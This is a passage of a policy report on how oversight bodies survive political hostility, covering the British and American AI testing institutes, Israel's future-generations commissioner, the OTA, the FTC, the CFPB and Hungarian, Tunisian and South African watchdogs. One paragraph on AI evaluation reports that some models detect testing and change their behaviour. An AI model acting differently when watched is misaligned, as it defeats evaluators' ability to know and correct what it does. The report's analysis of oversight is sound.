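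The British institute went through much less upheaval. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, who had already led the taskforce, stayed through the changes of government and name. According to ABC News, the American centre's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which would put the British figure at roughly $80 million a year. The institute has used its money to build a large technical team, and it makes Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use.

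The British institute's legal position is no stronger than the American centre's. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to create these rules or to give the institute a legal basis.

The institute also needs the companies' consent to test their models. Leading developers promised access at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and have often given it, but no law requires them to. A company that wants to avoid an awkward finding can hand over a model only a few days before release, or restrict what the testers may try. This seventh way of weakening an oversight body requires no government decision.

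Late or limited access is a bigger problem for AI than for most things that governments test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and orders them by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. The British institute comes fifth, just below the companies' own voluntary promises. Rost argues that disclosure is no longer enough at that end of the range, because some models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An evaluator then needs time and deep access to find out what a model would do outside the test, and the institute has to ask the company for both.

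### Why both still exist

In January 2025 many people expected Trump to close the American institute. There are three common explanations for why neither institute closed.

The first is that the institutes are useful for national security. Both moved towards security work in 2025, and the British budget suggests that ministers think their institute is worth the money. A parallel from outside AI is Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which has worked inside the Prime Minister's Office since 2009. Jones and colleagues note that the government could dissolve the centre if it upset influential people, but they think this is unlikely because the government has valued scenario planning since the 1980s and the head of the civil service praises the centre's work. A body can apparently survive without legal protection if the people in charge find it useful. But the same party has run Singapore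 for half a century, so the centre has never had to convince a new government.

The American record makes the security explanation less convincing. If security work protects a body, the centre should have gained in 2026, when the government became much more worried about models that can hack. Instead, the most sensitive work went to the NSA, while the centre got no new money and lost its director. Security work may have saved the centre in 2025 and made it a target for takeover a year later. A government that values a task can still give it to another body, and a small civilian office is badly placed to compete with an intelligence agency.

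The second explanation is that companies want a single point of contact in the federal government. The centre's official description promises one, and ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Unlike a guardian of future generations, the centre has an organised and wealthy constituency.

Companies' support has limits, though. Under the June order, developers deal with a framework designed by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, so the centre is no longer an obvious single contact. Companies can also support alternatives to the centre. Zhang reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. And companies may not care about the parts of the centre's work that matter most to the public. A developer gains from a private test that finds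 a flaw before release, but gains much less when the government publishes the flaw. The industry therefore has reason to defend the testing and stay quiet about the publishing, but there is too little evidence to say that it has done so.

The British case offers even weaker support. The British institute has no comparable role as the single point of contact with government, and its budget is larger than the American institute's.

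The remaining explanation for the institutes' survival is that their mandates changed. Both took on new names and priorities soon after new politicians arrived, which let those politicians treat an inherited body as their own. The two older bodies kept their mandates and closed. The Sustainable Development Commission was still checking departments' promises when the coalition closed it, and Cousteau resigned rather than chair a council under a president who was testing nuclear weapons.

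Four cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, and "willingness to change" gives the staff too much credit. Lutnick and Kyle changed the mandates, and employees could accept it or leave. The explanation is also nearly circular, since a government that rewrites a body's mandate has evidently decided to keep it. Both governments plausibly preferred rewriting the mandates to closing the institutes because they wanted some testing of advanced AI, already had people who could do it, and could redirect them without asking a legislature. Security concerns explain how the mandates changed, and industry support made keeping the institutes a little easier.

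On this view, the two institutes' weak legal basis helped them survive. A government that can change a body's leadership, priorities and publications by instruction has less reason to abolish it. If a statute had fixed the AI Safety Institute's mandate and protected its director, Trump's officials would have had to choose between accepting the institute as it was and fighting it in Congress. They might have lost, or they might have cut off its funding. Either way, the survival of the two institutes gives no reason to think that legal protection is unnecessary.

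### Whether the purpose survived

Accounts differ on whether the American centre is the same body as the earlier institute. NIST says that Lutnick "re-established" the institute. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, says that the government "dismantled and repurposed" it in less than two years, and cites this as proof that bodies housed in government are politically fragile. "Dismantled" is too strong, because the centre still tests models and publishes guidance under the same agency, so this report counts it as weakened.

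How serious the weakening is depends on what one thinks the centre was for. It can still do most of the work of giving the government its own knowledge of what new models can do, although the NSA now holds an important part of that work. The centre's unclassified tests cover some of the most serious dangers, and its measurement guides are useful to testers anywhere. Much less is left of its ability to help the public check companies' assurances about their products, because the government has paused some reports and officials close to the president have gained a say over the staff who write the rest.

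The British institute has kept more of its purpose. It dropped some subjects its founders had barely emphasised but continued the testing they created it to do. Critics could fairly object that bias is a real harm, and that a focus on "security" makes it easier for the government to judge risks by its own needs. Still, nothing in London resembled the American sequence of lost directors and paused reports. The legal basis was equally weak in both countries, so law can't explain the difference. British governments of both parties wanted roughly what the institute was doing, and the American government that took office in 2025 did not.

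Wallsten would avoid this dependence by moving some of the work out of government. He proposes a research institution with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of around $12 million a year, located well away from political capitals. It would be funded by an endowment that the donor could not take back and that a new government would find hard to cut off. But Wallsten notes that Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, so an institution outside government still needs the endowment and separate governance. His institution would study companies and governments without testing models or needing access to them, so it could criticise a weakened evaluator but not take over its work.

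Members of Congress have also tried to put the centre into law through bills. One draft would authorise $100 million for it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Until such a bill passes, a president could issue an instruction restoring the old institute's mandate and right to publish as easily as Trump's officials changed them, though rehiring the people who left would take longer.

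## Bodies protected by an ordinary statute

Opponents of a body created by statute have often avoided a vote on repeal and first used appointments, budgets or orders to staff against it. Israel had been without a commissioner for future generations for four years when the Knesset, its parliament, repealed the law that created the office. The US Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, but the law that created it is still in force.

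### Israel: an office that existed only on paper

The Knesset created its Commissioner for Future Generations on 19 March 2001 by adding a chapter to the law that governs its own work. The idea came from Yosef "Tommy" Lapid, leader of the secular liberal party Shinui. In *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, Kopča (2024) recounts that Lapid's first draft proposed an independent public corporation that ministers would have to consult before issuing regulations in its field. The governing coalition accepted only a smaller office inside parliament. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, became the first commissioner. The Knesset's minutes of a committee meeting on Lapid's bill, *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (2000), list him as the committee's legal adviser.

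The final text, the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), listed twelve policy areas, including health, education, natural resources, technology and the economy, but not defence or foreign affairs. The commissioner received a copy of every bill, could attend any committee meeting and could demand information from public bodies. He served a five-year term and could serve again. The Speaker could dismiss him only for unbecoming conduct, lasting incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only after a hearing and with the consent of the House Committee, which manages the Knesset's own affairs. The office had its own line in the Knesset's budget.

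The office was best known for its power to delay bills, but that power was weaker in the statute than its reputation suggests. When the commissioner marked a bill as important for future generations, the committee chair had to invite him to discuss it and allow him "reasonable time" to prepare an opinion, but the chair decided how much time was reasonable. In World Future Council's *Knesset Paper* (2016), the commission claimed broader powers, including the means to prevent harmful laws and the authority to initiate bills. The statute mentions neither. Jones and colleagues nevertheless call the power to delay an effective veto, which may be fair in practice because a short delay can kill a bill near the end of a session.

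Shoham later told the House Committee that in his five years the office had dealt with 273 matters, including 93 bills, and had written 145 opinions and position papers and 73 recommendations on legislation. Kopča, relying on a later Israeli account, reports two of these figures as 93 bills that passed and 73 that failed. Shoham did not claim that, so the common belief that 93 of the office's initiatives succeeded is probably a misreading.

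Legislators objected to the office's cost and to its interference in their work. The minutes of a House Committee meeting on 30 October 2006, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006), record the dispute about cost. Avigdor Yitzhaki, the chairman of the governing coalition, who had introduced a bill to abolish the office, put its budget at 5 million shekels a year. Shoham replied that it was 2.3 million, or roughly €400,000 at the time, and that this paid for six posts including his own. (Other accounts put his staff at four at most.) He suggested that a successor could be paid less. If money had been the main problem, that offer would have done much to solve it, and Shoham's former deputy, Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, told Kopča that the budget was an excuse.

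The complaint about interference was more serious. Yariv Levin, who chaired the House Committee in 2010, accepted that legislators needed forecasts but objected to an appointed official drawing conclusions from them. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but not with the "Oracle of Delphi". He was free to reject the commissioner's advice, but then he started the public debate at a disadvantage. His colleague Moshe Gafni complained that legislators already had to worry about legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the Supreme Court. Another member accused the office of "determining morally what is good and what is bad", according to FDSD, a British charity that works on democracy and sustainability.

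Many of these legislators were happy to use the Knesset's research centre, which answered their questions and, according to Shoham, was not allowed to give opinions. David Azoulay, who chaired the Interior Committee, said that in ten years as a member he had hardly used the commissioner but had used the research centre a lot. The commissioner's defenders replied, reasonably, that an office that only answers questions cannot warn of problems nobody has noticed. But members resented warnings they had not asked for.

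**The empty post.** Israel's March 2006 election brought a new Speaker, Dalia Itzik. Shoham's term was due to end that November. Under the statute, the Speaker had to appoint a search committee, and a new commissioner should have been chosen between 90 and 30 days before the term ended. But the deadline applied only "as far as possible", and nobody else could make the appointment if the Speaker did not.

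Itzik wanted to reorganise the office first. At the October meeting, Shelly Yachimovich, a Labour member, argued that the deadline had passed and that the Knesset was breaking its own law. Itzik disputed the date. Yitzhaki said he was not dismissing anyone, but that once the Knesset chose a new commissioner it would be hard to change anything for five years, so the gap between terms was the time to act. The protected term thus gave opponents a reason to leave the post empty.

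The Speaker appointed no successor. Rachlevsky told Kopča that a petition to the Supreme Court asked for an appointment, but none followed. A Reichman University paper on the office, written in Hebrew, reports that some of the staff moved to other jobs in the Knesset and others lost their jobs.

To prevent such a gap, the law required the Speaker to name a stand-in from the commissioner's staff, who would have all the commissioner's powers until a successor arrived. This weakens the case for holdover rules, at least in that form, because the same Speaker who delayed the main appointment also controlled the stand-in's, and once the staff had gone there was nobody to choose from.

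Yitzhaki's bill did not become law, and the statute stayed in force without a commissioner for four years. In November 2010, Levin and Gafni brought a new bill to repeal it to the House Committee. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010) records the meeting. Gafni argued that laws should be obeyed and that the Knesset, by leaving the post vacant, was breaking a law it had passed itself, so it ought to repeal that law. Rachel Adatto of Kadima, by then the largest opposition party, said her party also supported repeal.

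Shoham offered to give up the power to delay bills. A student union and an umbrella group of environmental organisations proposed a reduced office, and one idea was to let each new Knesset replace the commissioner. Levin called their proposal worse than the existing law. The committee approved the repeal bill by four votes to one.

Sources disagree about when the office ended, but the most accurate account is that it stopped working in late 2006 and the Knesset abolished it in December 2010. The accounts by Jones and colleagues and by Rose stop in 2006, when the work ended. Kopča dates the abolition to 2007, but this cannot be the legal date, because Levin told his committee in November 2010 that a commissioner still existed in law, though not in practice. Reichman University dates the removal of the provisions to December 2010, and the explanatory notes to a later Knesset bill to revive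 the office also date the abolition to 2010.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Over two decades the OTA produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million and roughly 140 permanent staff, and it hired outside experts for particular studies.

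Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and cutting Congress's own staff was a way to show that they meant it. They had several arguments for choosing the OTA:

- Its studies often took more than a year, so some arrived after the vote they were supposed to inform.
- Congress could get similar advice from its research service, its audit office or the National Academies.
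- Some conservatives thought the office leaned left, and still resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme.

The complaint about speed was fair. The saving was only about one per cent of what Congress spent on itself, though, and supporters replied that a single good study could save the government far more. The charge of bias was hard to reconcile with a board on which both parties had equal votes. The OTA's biggest weakness was probably that it worked mainly for committee leaders, so most members of Congress would barely notice its absence.

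Some Republicans defended the OTA. One of them, Amo Houghton of New York, persuaded the House in June 1995 to fund a smaller office with money taken from the Library of Congress. The Senate refused, the final budget left the OTA out, and it closed at the end of September.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by cutting its funding, without repealing the 1972 act that created it. A repeal bill would have needed its own debate and faced the usual obstacles in the Senate. The OTA's funding was part of a yearly budget bill that Congress had to pass anyway, so the office could be closed if its supporters lost the vote in any one year.

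The act is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried repeatedly to restore its funding. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against a proposal by Mark Takano, another Democrat, to provide $2.5 million. The next year the House included $6 million in its budget bill, but the Senate did not agree.

By then the OTA also had a competitor in Congress's audit office, which had begun doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Members could reasonably ask why they should pay for a second body to do the same work. The Israeli office had faced the same problem with the Knesset's research centre. A statute may keep a body legally in existence while other organisations take over its work and its supporters.

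### Removal protection in American law

Many American regulators are commissions whose members serve fixed terms and have statutory protection against removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with monopolies and consumer protection, has a statute that lists the causes for dismissal as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary in the case known as *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court ruled that the president could not dismiss an FTC commissioner at will, reasoning that the commission acted partly like a legislature, by investigating and reporting, and partly like a court, by deciding cases.

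Critics never accepted limits on the president's power to dismiss agency officials. They argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that a president who cannot dismiss the officials who enforce the law does not control its enforcement, which leaves voters with nobody to hold responsible. Defenders answered that Congress creates the agencies and may decide how they work, and that some decisions are better when the people who make them do not fear for their jobs.

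The Court sided with the critics in stages. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled five to four that Congress could not protect the single director of an agency with substantial executive power from dismissal at will. The majority read *Humphrey's Executor* narrowly, as a rule for expert commissions with several members and little executive power. The Court struck out the director's protection but left the rest of the bureau's statute in force. The ruling helped President Joe Biden a few months later, when the director, a Donald Trump appointee, resigned at Biden's request.

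Trump then challenged the older rule directly in March 2025 by dismissing both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals in independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement based on the 1935 precedent. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out while it considered the case. BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reported that Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

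In its final decision on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional, and expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

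The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court did not let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation about her mortgage applications. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that in the Slaughter case he conceded that some offices created by Congress do not exercise executive power, and gave the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples. An agency that investigates companies and takes them to court will find it hard to qualify as such an office.

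Slaughter was off the FTC for most of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the ruling, so removal protection did little for her even while the precedent stood. The commission still exists, with all its powers. By law, no more than three of its five members may belong to one party, but a president can dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty.

Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the assumption that they would be fairly independent of the White House. Since the ruling, they still have those powers, but the president can direct how they use them. That is an improvement for someone who worries mainly about unaccountable officials. But an agency under the president's direction may be worse than no agency for someone who wants an oversight body that can investigate the president's allies, because a president can use a strong regulator against opponents.

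### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The law still protects the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) but no longer protects its director from dismissal. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to supervise how banks and lenders treat their customers. Its founders expected the industry to lobby against it every year, so they kept it out of the annual budget. Instead, the director requests what is "reasonably necessary" from the Federal Reserve, which must pay it up to a cap. The original cap was 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

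Lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which requires Congress to approve federal spending. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2024 by seven votes to two, holding that a law gives the required approval if it names the source and purpose of the money.

The founders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had planned for a hostile Congress but assumed a friendly director. After *Seila Law*, a new president could immediately install a hostile director, who could stop requesting money from the Federal Reserve. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting director, had already requested no money for one quarter in 2018.

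In February 2025 Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and soon made Russell Vought, his budget chief, acting director. Vought ordered the staff to stop almost all work, closed the headquarters and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for now, since it still had about $700 million. The bureau dropped lawsuits against large firms, including Capital One and the operator of the payment network Zelle. In April it announced that it would halve its inspections of financial companies.

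Its staff union and several other groups went to court. They argued that a president cannot close by order what Congress created by law. The government replied that it wanted only a smaller bureau that would still carry out its legal duties. The main rulings and decisions came in quick succession:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Judge Amy Berman Jackson finds that the government is trying to close the bureau, and forbids mass dismissals |
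| April 2025 | An appeals court allows dismissals of staff whom the bureau does not need for its legal duties |
| April 2025 | The bureau sends notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff; Jackson blocks them, and the appeals court restores the full ban |
| July 2025 | Congress lowers the funding cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent |
| August 2025 | An appeals panel rules for the government, two to one, but its ruling does not take effect at once |
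| December 2025 | The full appeals court sets the panel's ruling aside and agrees to hear the case again |
| December 2025 | Jackson rules that the bureau may not let its money run out on the government's new theory |
| January 2026 | Vought asks the Federal Reserve for $145 million |

Under the 2010 act, the bureau's money comes from the "earnings" of the Federal Reserve. In November 2025 government lawyers made a new argument that "earnings" meant profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none to share because it had been losing money since 2022. Jackson rejected this reading because the Federal Reserve still had plenty of income.

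Without the lawsuit, about nine in ten of the bureau's staff would probably have left in the spring of 2025. The lawsuit worked partly because the statute is specific. It requires the bureau to handle complaints and to run named offices for groups such as older people and members of the armed forces, and a judge can check whether a bureau with 200 employees can still do that. Terry Moe complained that fearful founders load American agencies with detailed rules. Here the rules slowed an attempt to shut an agency down, although they must also have made it less efficient in ordinary times.

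But a judge can hardly make an unwilling director investigate a bank. The ban on mass dismissals kept the bureau's staff in their jobs while the bureau did much less work. Congress needed no legal theory to lower the bureau's funding cap in July 2025, since an ordinary majority can lower a cap that an earlier majority set.

### What delay is worth

The table compares the date when each attack took effect with the date when the law changed.

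| Body | Attack took effect | Change in the law | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | Late 2006 | Repeal in December 2010 | Empty post |
| OTA | September 1995 | None | No money |
| FTC | March 2025 | Protection struck down in June 2026 | Dismissals |
| CFPB | February 2025 | Lower funding cap in July 2025; founding act still in force | New head, stopped work |

In these cases the statutes delayed formal abolition for years but did little to keep the bodies working. They did not protect posts, funding or leadership, though they gave the mandate some protection, at least where the law listed duties that someone could enforce in court. Repeal is harder when the government does not control every chamber of the legislature, as an Australian government found when it tried to close several climate bodies.

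Delay helps a body if a friendlier government takes office before the body collapses. A few months' delay is seldom enough, because new governments tend to attack early. Yitzhaki's proposal reached the House Committee seven months after the Israeli election, the OTA closed nine months after the new Congress first met, and Vought stopped the CFPB's work within three weeks of Trump's return to office. In each case the next national election was more than a year away.

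Even a long delay may not help. Israel's government changed in 2009, while the commissioner's statute was still in force, and the new majority repealed it. Democrats have twice controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency since the OTA closed, and they didn't reopen it. Rachlevsky told Kopča that proposals to revive the Israeli office had failed in every parliamentary term since its abolition. Politicians who would have voted to keep a working body may not want to spend time and money on rebuilding one.

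Suppose a hostile government has an even chance of losing the next election, and its successor would leave a working body alone but has only a one-in-three chance of rebuilding an empty one. The body then has a one-in-six chance of coming back if the statute preserves only its legal existence, compared with a one-in-two chance of surviving if the statute keeps its staff at work until the election. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is the reason to care less about how hard a statute is to repeal and more about whether it keeps staff in their posts, with funding, while the body's future is disputed.

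## Bodies written into a constitution

A constitutional clause can protect an oversight body from a government with an ordinary majority, but it does much less against one that can rewrite the constitution. Hungary's government had that power in 2011, as did Tunisia's president in 2022. South Africa's governing party lacked it when the Public Protector investigated the president, and she served her full term.

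### The Hungarian ombudsman

The idea for Hungary's office came from the environmental group Védegylet ("Protect the Future"). In 2000 it published a draft law by László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court. No party took it up at first. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) describes how Védegylet and its allies then ran a "shadow" ombudsman, which took on cases and published yearly reports as if the law had passed. Two attempts to bring the bill to parliament failed before all the parties agreed in 2007. By then Sólyom was President of the Republic. In May 2008 parliament elected his nominee, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, for six years.

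The office was only loosely tied to the constitution. The constitution of the time guaranteed a right to a healthy environment and let parliament elect special ombudsmen for particular rights, but it didn't mention future generations. An amendment to the ombudsman statute created the office, which was protected by a rule that two-thirds of the members present had to approve any change to that statute.

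Fülöp had a staff of 34 and unusually strong powers, which Krajnyák (2023) sets out in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*. He could call on anyone illegally damaging the environment to stop. If the response didn't satisfy him, he could ask a court to ban the activity and make the polluter repair the damage. He could also take laws to the Constitutional Court himself.

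Jones and colleagues credit the office with over 200 substantive cases a year. They call these legal cases, but most were probably investigations that ended in a recommendation. Krajnyák notes that the ombudsman seldom used his powers against polluters, because that was largely the job of the environmental authorities. The office also opened investigations at nearly the same rate in its first 18 months. The power to sue may still have helped, since firms have more reason to answer a letter from the office if they know they could end up in court.

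### How a two-thirds majority replaced it

In April 2010 the alliance led by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote. The electoral system turned this into 263 of 386 seats, just over two-thirds.

A clause from the 1990s also required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But this requirement did not apply to deleting the clause itself, so the government deleted it with a two-thirds vote in July 2010. In April 2011 parliament adopted the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44, while most of the opposition stayed away.

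Hungary had four parliamentary commissioners at the time, for civil rights, data protection, national minorities and future generations. On 1 January 2012, three of them became a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights with two deputies, one for minorities and one for future generations. Data protection went to a new authority outside parliament. Accounts of the reform, including the one by Jones and colleagues, often mistakenly describe all four as merged.

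According to Bándi in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations*, the drafters merged the offices because they preferred one general ombudsman to several strong specialists. Supporters of the change feared that separate ombudsmen would interpret the same rights in conflicting ways. Jones and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the office for future generations had annoyed the government and private firms. The merger affected every special ombudsman, including the one for minorities, which counts against the idea that Fülöp was the target. But the wish for a tidier structure can't explain why the new law left out the power to take polluters to court, since the merged office could have kept it.

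Fülöp argued that environmental cases need experts in law, energy, transport and planning, and that a deputy inside a hierarchy would struggle to bring them together. He asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the separate offices. By the time the court ruled in June 2012, his office had been merged into that of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who inherited the case and didn't want to continue it. The court rejected the motion. A designer who wants a body to be able to defend itself in court should therefore make sure that someone other than its legal successor can take over the claim.

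Fülöp stayed on as deputy for a short time and resigned in 2012.

### What the deputy can still do

The table compares the two posts.

| Power | Ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a separate office | Yes | No |
| Investigate complaints | Independently | Together with the Commissioner |
| Open an investigation without a complaint | Independently | May propose it to the Commissioner |
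| Go to the Constitutional Court | Directly | Through the Commissioner |
| Call on polluters to stop | Yes | No |
| Ask a court to ban damage | Yes | No |
| Propose and comment on laws | Yes | Yes |

The deputy can also publish opinions, speak to parliamentary committees and intervene when courts review official decisions on the environment. Debisso and Marcel Szabó defend the arrangement, though Szabó served as deputy and so is defending his own record. They argue that the deputy acts independently within the field, and that a general human rights office is useful where the interests of present and future people overlap. Their example is the town of Ózd, which shut off public standpipes in the summer of 2013 because poor families had unpaid bills. The Commissioner and Szabó, then the deputy, reported jointly that everyone has a right to a minimum of drinking water.

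Two court cases support him, though. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on a brief from the Commissioner and the deputy when it ruled that the state could not sell protected natural areas without legal guarantees for their preservation. In 2018 it struck down a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells. The President of the Republic, who brought that case, cited the deputy's arguments. Both rulings rest on Article P of the Fundamental Law, which obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources "for future generations". Fülöp had lobbied for wording of this kind while parliament was drafting the Fundamental Law, which also ended his office.

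The new arrangement depends heavily on the Commissioner, because the deputy needs the Commissioner's consent for the strongest steps and can do little if the Commissioner prefers not to act. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Hungary’s Democratic Transition Faces a Structural Obstacle*, Ákos Kozma, Commissioner from 2019 to 2025, was so passive that Hungary's ombudsman system lost its top international rating.

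Parliament has at least kept the deputy's post filled. It elected Szabó in October 2012 by 335 votes to 6. He left for the Constitutional Court in 2016, and in February 2017 Gyula Bándi won the post by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. Fidesz and its partner held 131 of the 199 seats by then, so dozens of opposition members must have voted for him. Bándi won a second six-year term in December 2022. Imre Juhász, a former president of the Constitutional Court, replaced Kozma as Commissioner in 2025.

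### The data protection commissioner

The same reform ended the term of András Jóri, the data protection commissioner, almost three years early. He had been elected in September 2008 for six years. The government replaced his office with a new authority and appointed someone else to lead it.

Unlike Fülöp, he had European law on his side. A 1995 directive required every member state to have data protection authorities that acted with "complete independence". The European Commission took Hungary to the EU Court of Justice in case C-288/12. Hungary replied that it had merely changed the institutional model, which states are free to do. The court agreed, but ruled in April 2014 that a state making such a change must still let the head of the authority finish the term unless there are legal grounds for dismissal. The court reasoned that if governments could cut terms short, officials might comply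 in advance with what politicians want.

Jóri never got his job back. The government apologised and paid him compensation, and the head of the new authority stayed in office. The ruling came more than two years after his removal and five months before his term would have ended.

Protection from outside the state therefore had consequences for the government but did not reverse the removal. It also covered only the body that EU law required. Parliament ended Fülöp's office on the same day as Jóri's and by the same method, but no directive required an ombudsman for future generations, so the Commission had no comparable case to bring. The ruling probably helped data protection officials elsewhere more than it helped Jóri, since other governments now know that early removal is unlawful.

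The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result for András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court. He had criticised the government's judicial reforms, and the new constitution ended his term early. In 2016 the court found that Hungary had violated his rights, and it awarded him money, but he didn't return to his post either. In August 2026 a new parliament elected him President of the Republic, as the Embassy of Hungary in Bucharest reported in *András Baka is the new President of Hungary* (2026).

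### A second two-thirds majority

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, ending Orbán's 16 years in power (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). Tisza can now change the Fundamental Law alone, as Fidesz could change the constitution in 2010.

A long protected term helps a party loyalist as much as an independent official. Orbán's governments used fixed terms to keep their own appointees in office. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee lists 33 senior officials from the Fidesz years, 32 of whom could still be in their posts two years later. One was Péter Polt, president of the Constitutional Court, whose term ran until 2037.

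In July parliament adopted the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law. The amendment ended the terms of Polt and of the President, Tamás Sulyok, and removed constitutional judges over 70 (Thorpe, 2026, *Hungary's parliament approves constitutional amendment to remove president*). Sulyok objected but signed it because he thought the constitution obliged him to.

It is hard to say whether this was legitimate. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) accepts that restoring the rule of law can justify a one-off exception to the ban on removing protected officials, provided the government offers proper guarantees. In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that the government's plan lacked such guarantees and criticised the five-day consultation. Whatever the merits of its purpose, the government used the same method Fidesz used in 2011, and another government with two-thirds of the seats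 could use it again.

The amendment's most prominent measures didn't concern the deputy for future generations, but the government is also preparing a new constitution. According to Népszava's *Melléthei-Barna Márton szerint másfél-két éven belül jön az új választási törvény* (2026), Tisza's head of legal affairs expects a referendum on it. He also promised an electoral law that would make it unlikely for one party to win two-thirds of the seats again, which could protect Hungary's constitutional bodies better than any clause about them.

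### Tunisia's commission that never opened

Tunisia adopted a new constitution in January 2014, three years after its revolution. Article 129 provided for a Commission for Sustainable Development and the Rights of Future Generations, one of five independent constitutional bodies. Parliament would have to consult it on economic, social and environmental bills and on development plans. Its members would serve a single six-year term.

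The commission was never set up. Parliament took until July 2019 to pass the law on how the commission would work, and then didn't elect any members. The constitution set no deadline for electing them and gave nobody else the power to appoint them.

Tunisia's Constitutional Court had the same problem on a larger scale. Parliament had to elect four of its twelve judges by a two-thirds majority, and in seven years the parties agreed on only one. A high threshold for appointments is meant to produce independent members, but it also lets a minority block the appointments a body needs to open. Without the court, nobody had clear authority to rule on the president's subsequent actions.

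In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. A year later he put a new constitution to a referendum, which passed with about 95 per cent of the votes on a turnout of roughly 30 per cent. It kept only one of the five bodies in the 2014 constitution, the electoral authority, and dropped the commission. The commission had no office, staff or record, so Saied had nothing to close. An advisory commission could hardly have stopped him, but one that had operated for seven years would have left some record of its work.

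### South Africa's Scorpions and Public Protector

South Africa had an anti-corruption unit under an ordinary statute and a watchdog under the constitution, and both investigated Jacob Zuma.

The Directorate of Special Operations, known as the Scorpions, began work in 1999 inside the national prosecuting authority. It put detectives and prosecutors on the same teams and won most of its cases. It also pursued powerful people in the governing African National Congress (ANC), including Zuma and the national police commissioner. In December 2007 the ANC elected Zuma as its leader and resolved at the same conference to dissolve the unit. Prosecutors charged him with corruption days later.

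The ANC argued that detectives belonged in the police, and that the Scorpions leaked to the press and staged dramatic raids. These complaints had some basis, but a judicial inquiry had recommended that the unit stay with the prosecutors. Parliament voted to disband the Scorpions in October 2008, and a new police unit called the Hawks replaced them in 2009.

Hugh Glenister, a businessman, went to court, and in March 2011 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled five to four that the state has a constitutional duty to maintain an adequately independent anti-corruption body, and that the Hawks were not independent enough. The constitution doesn't mention such a body. The majority derived the duty from the state's general obligation to protect rights, read together with the anti-corruption treaties the country had signed. The minority thought this went further than the text allowed.

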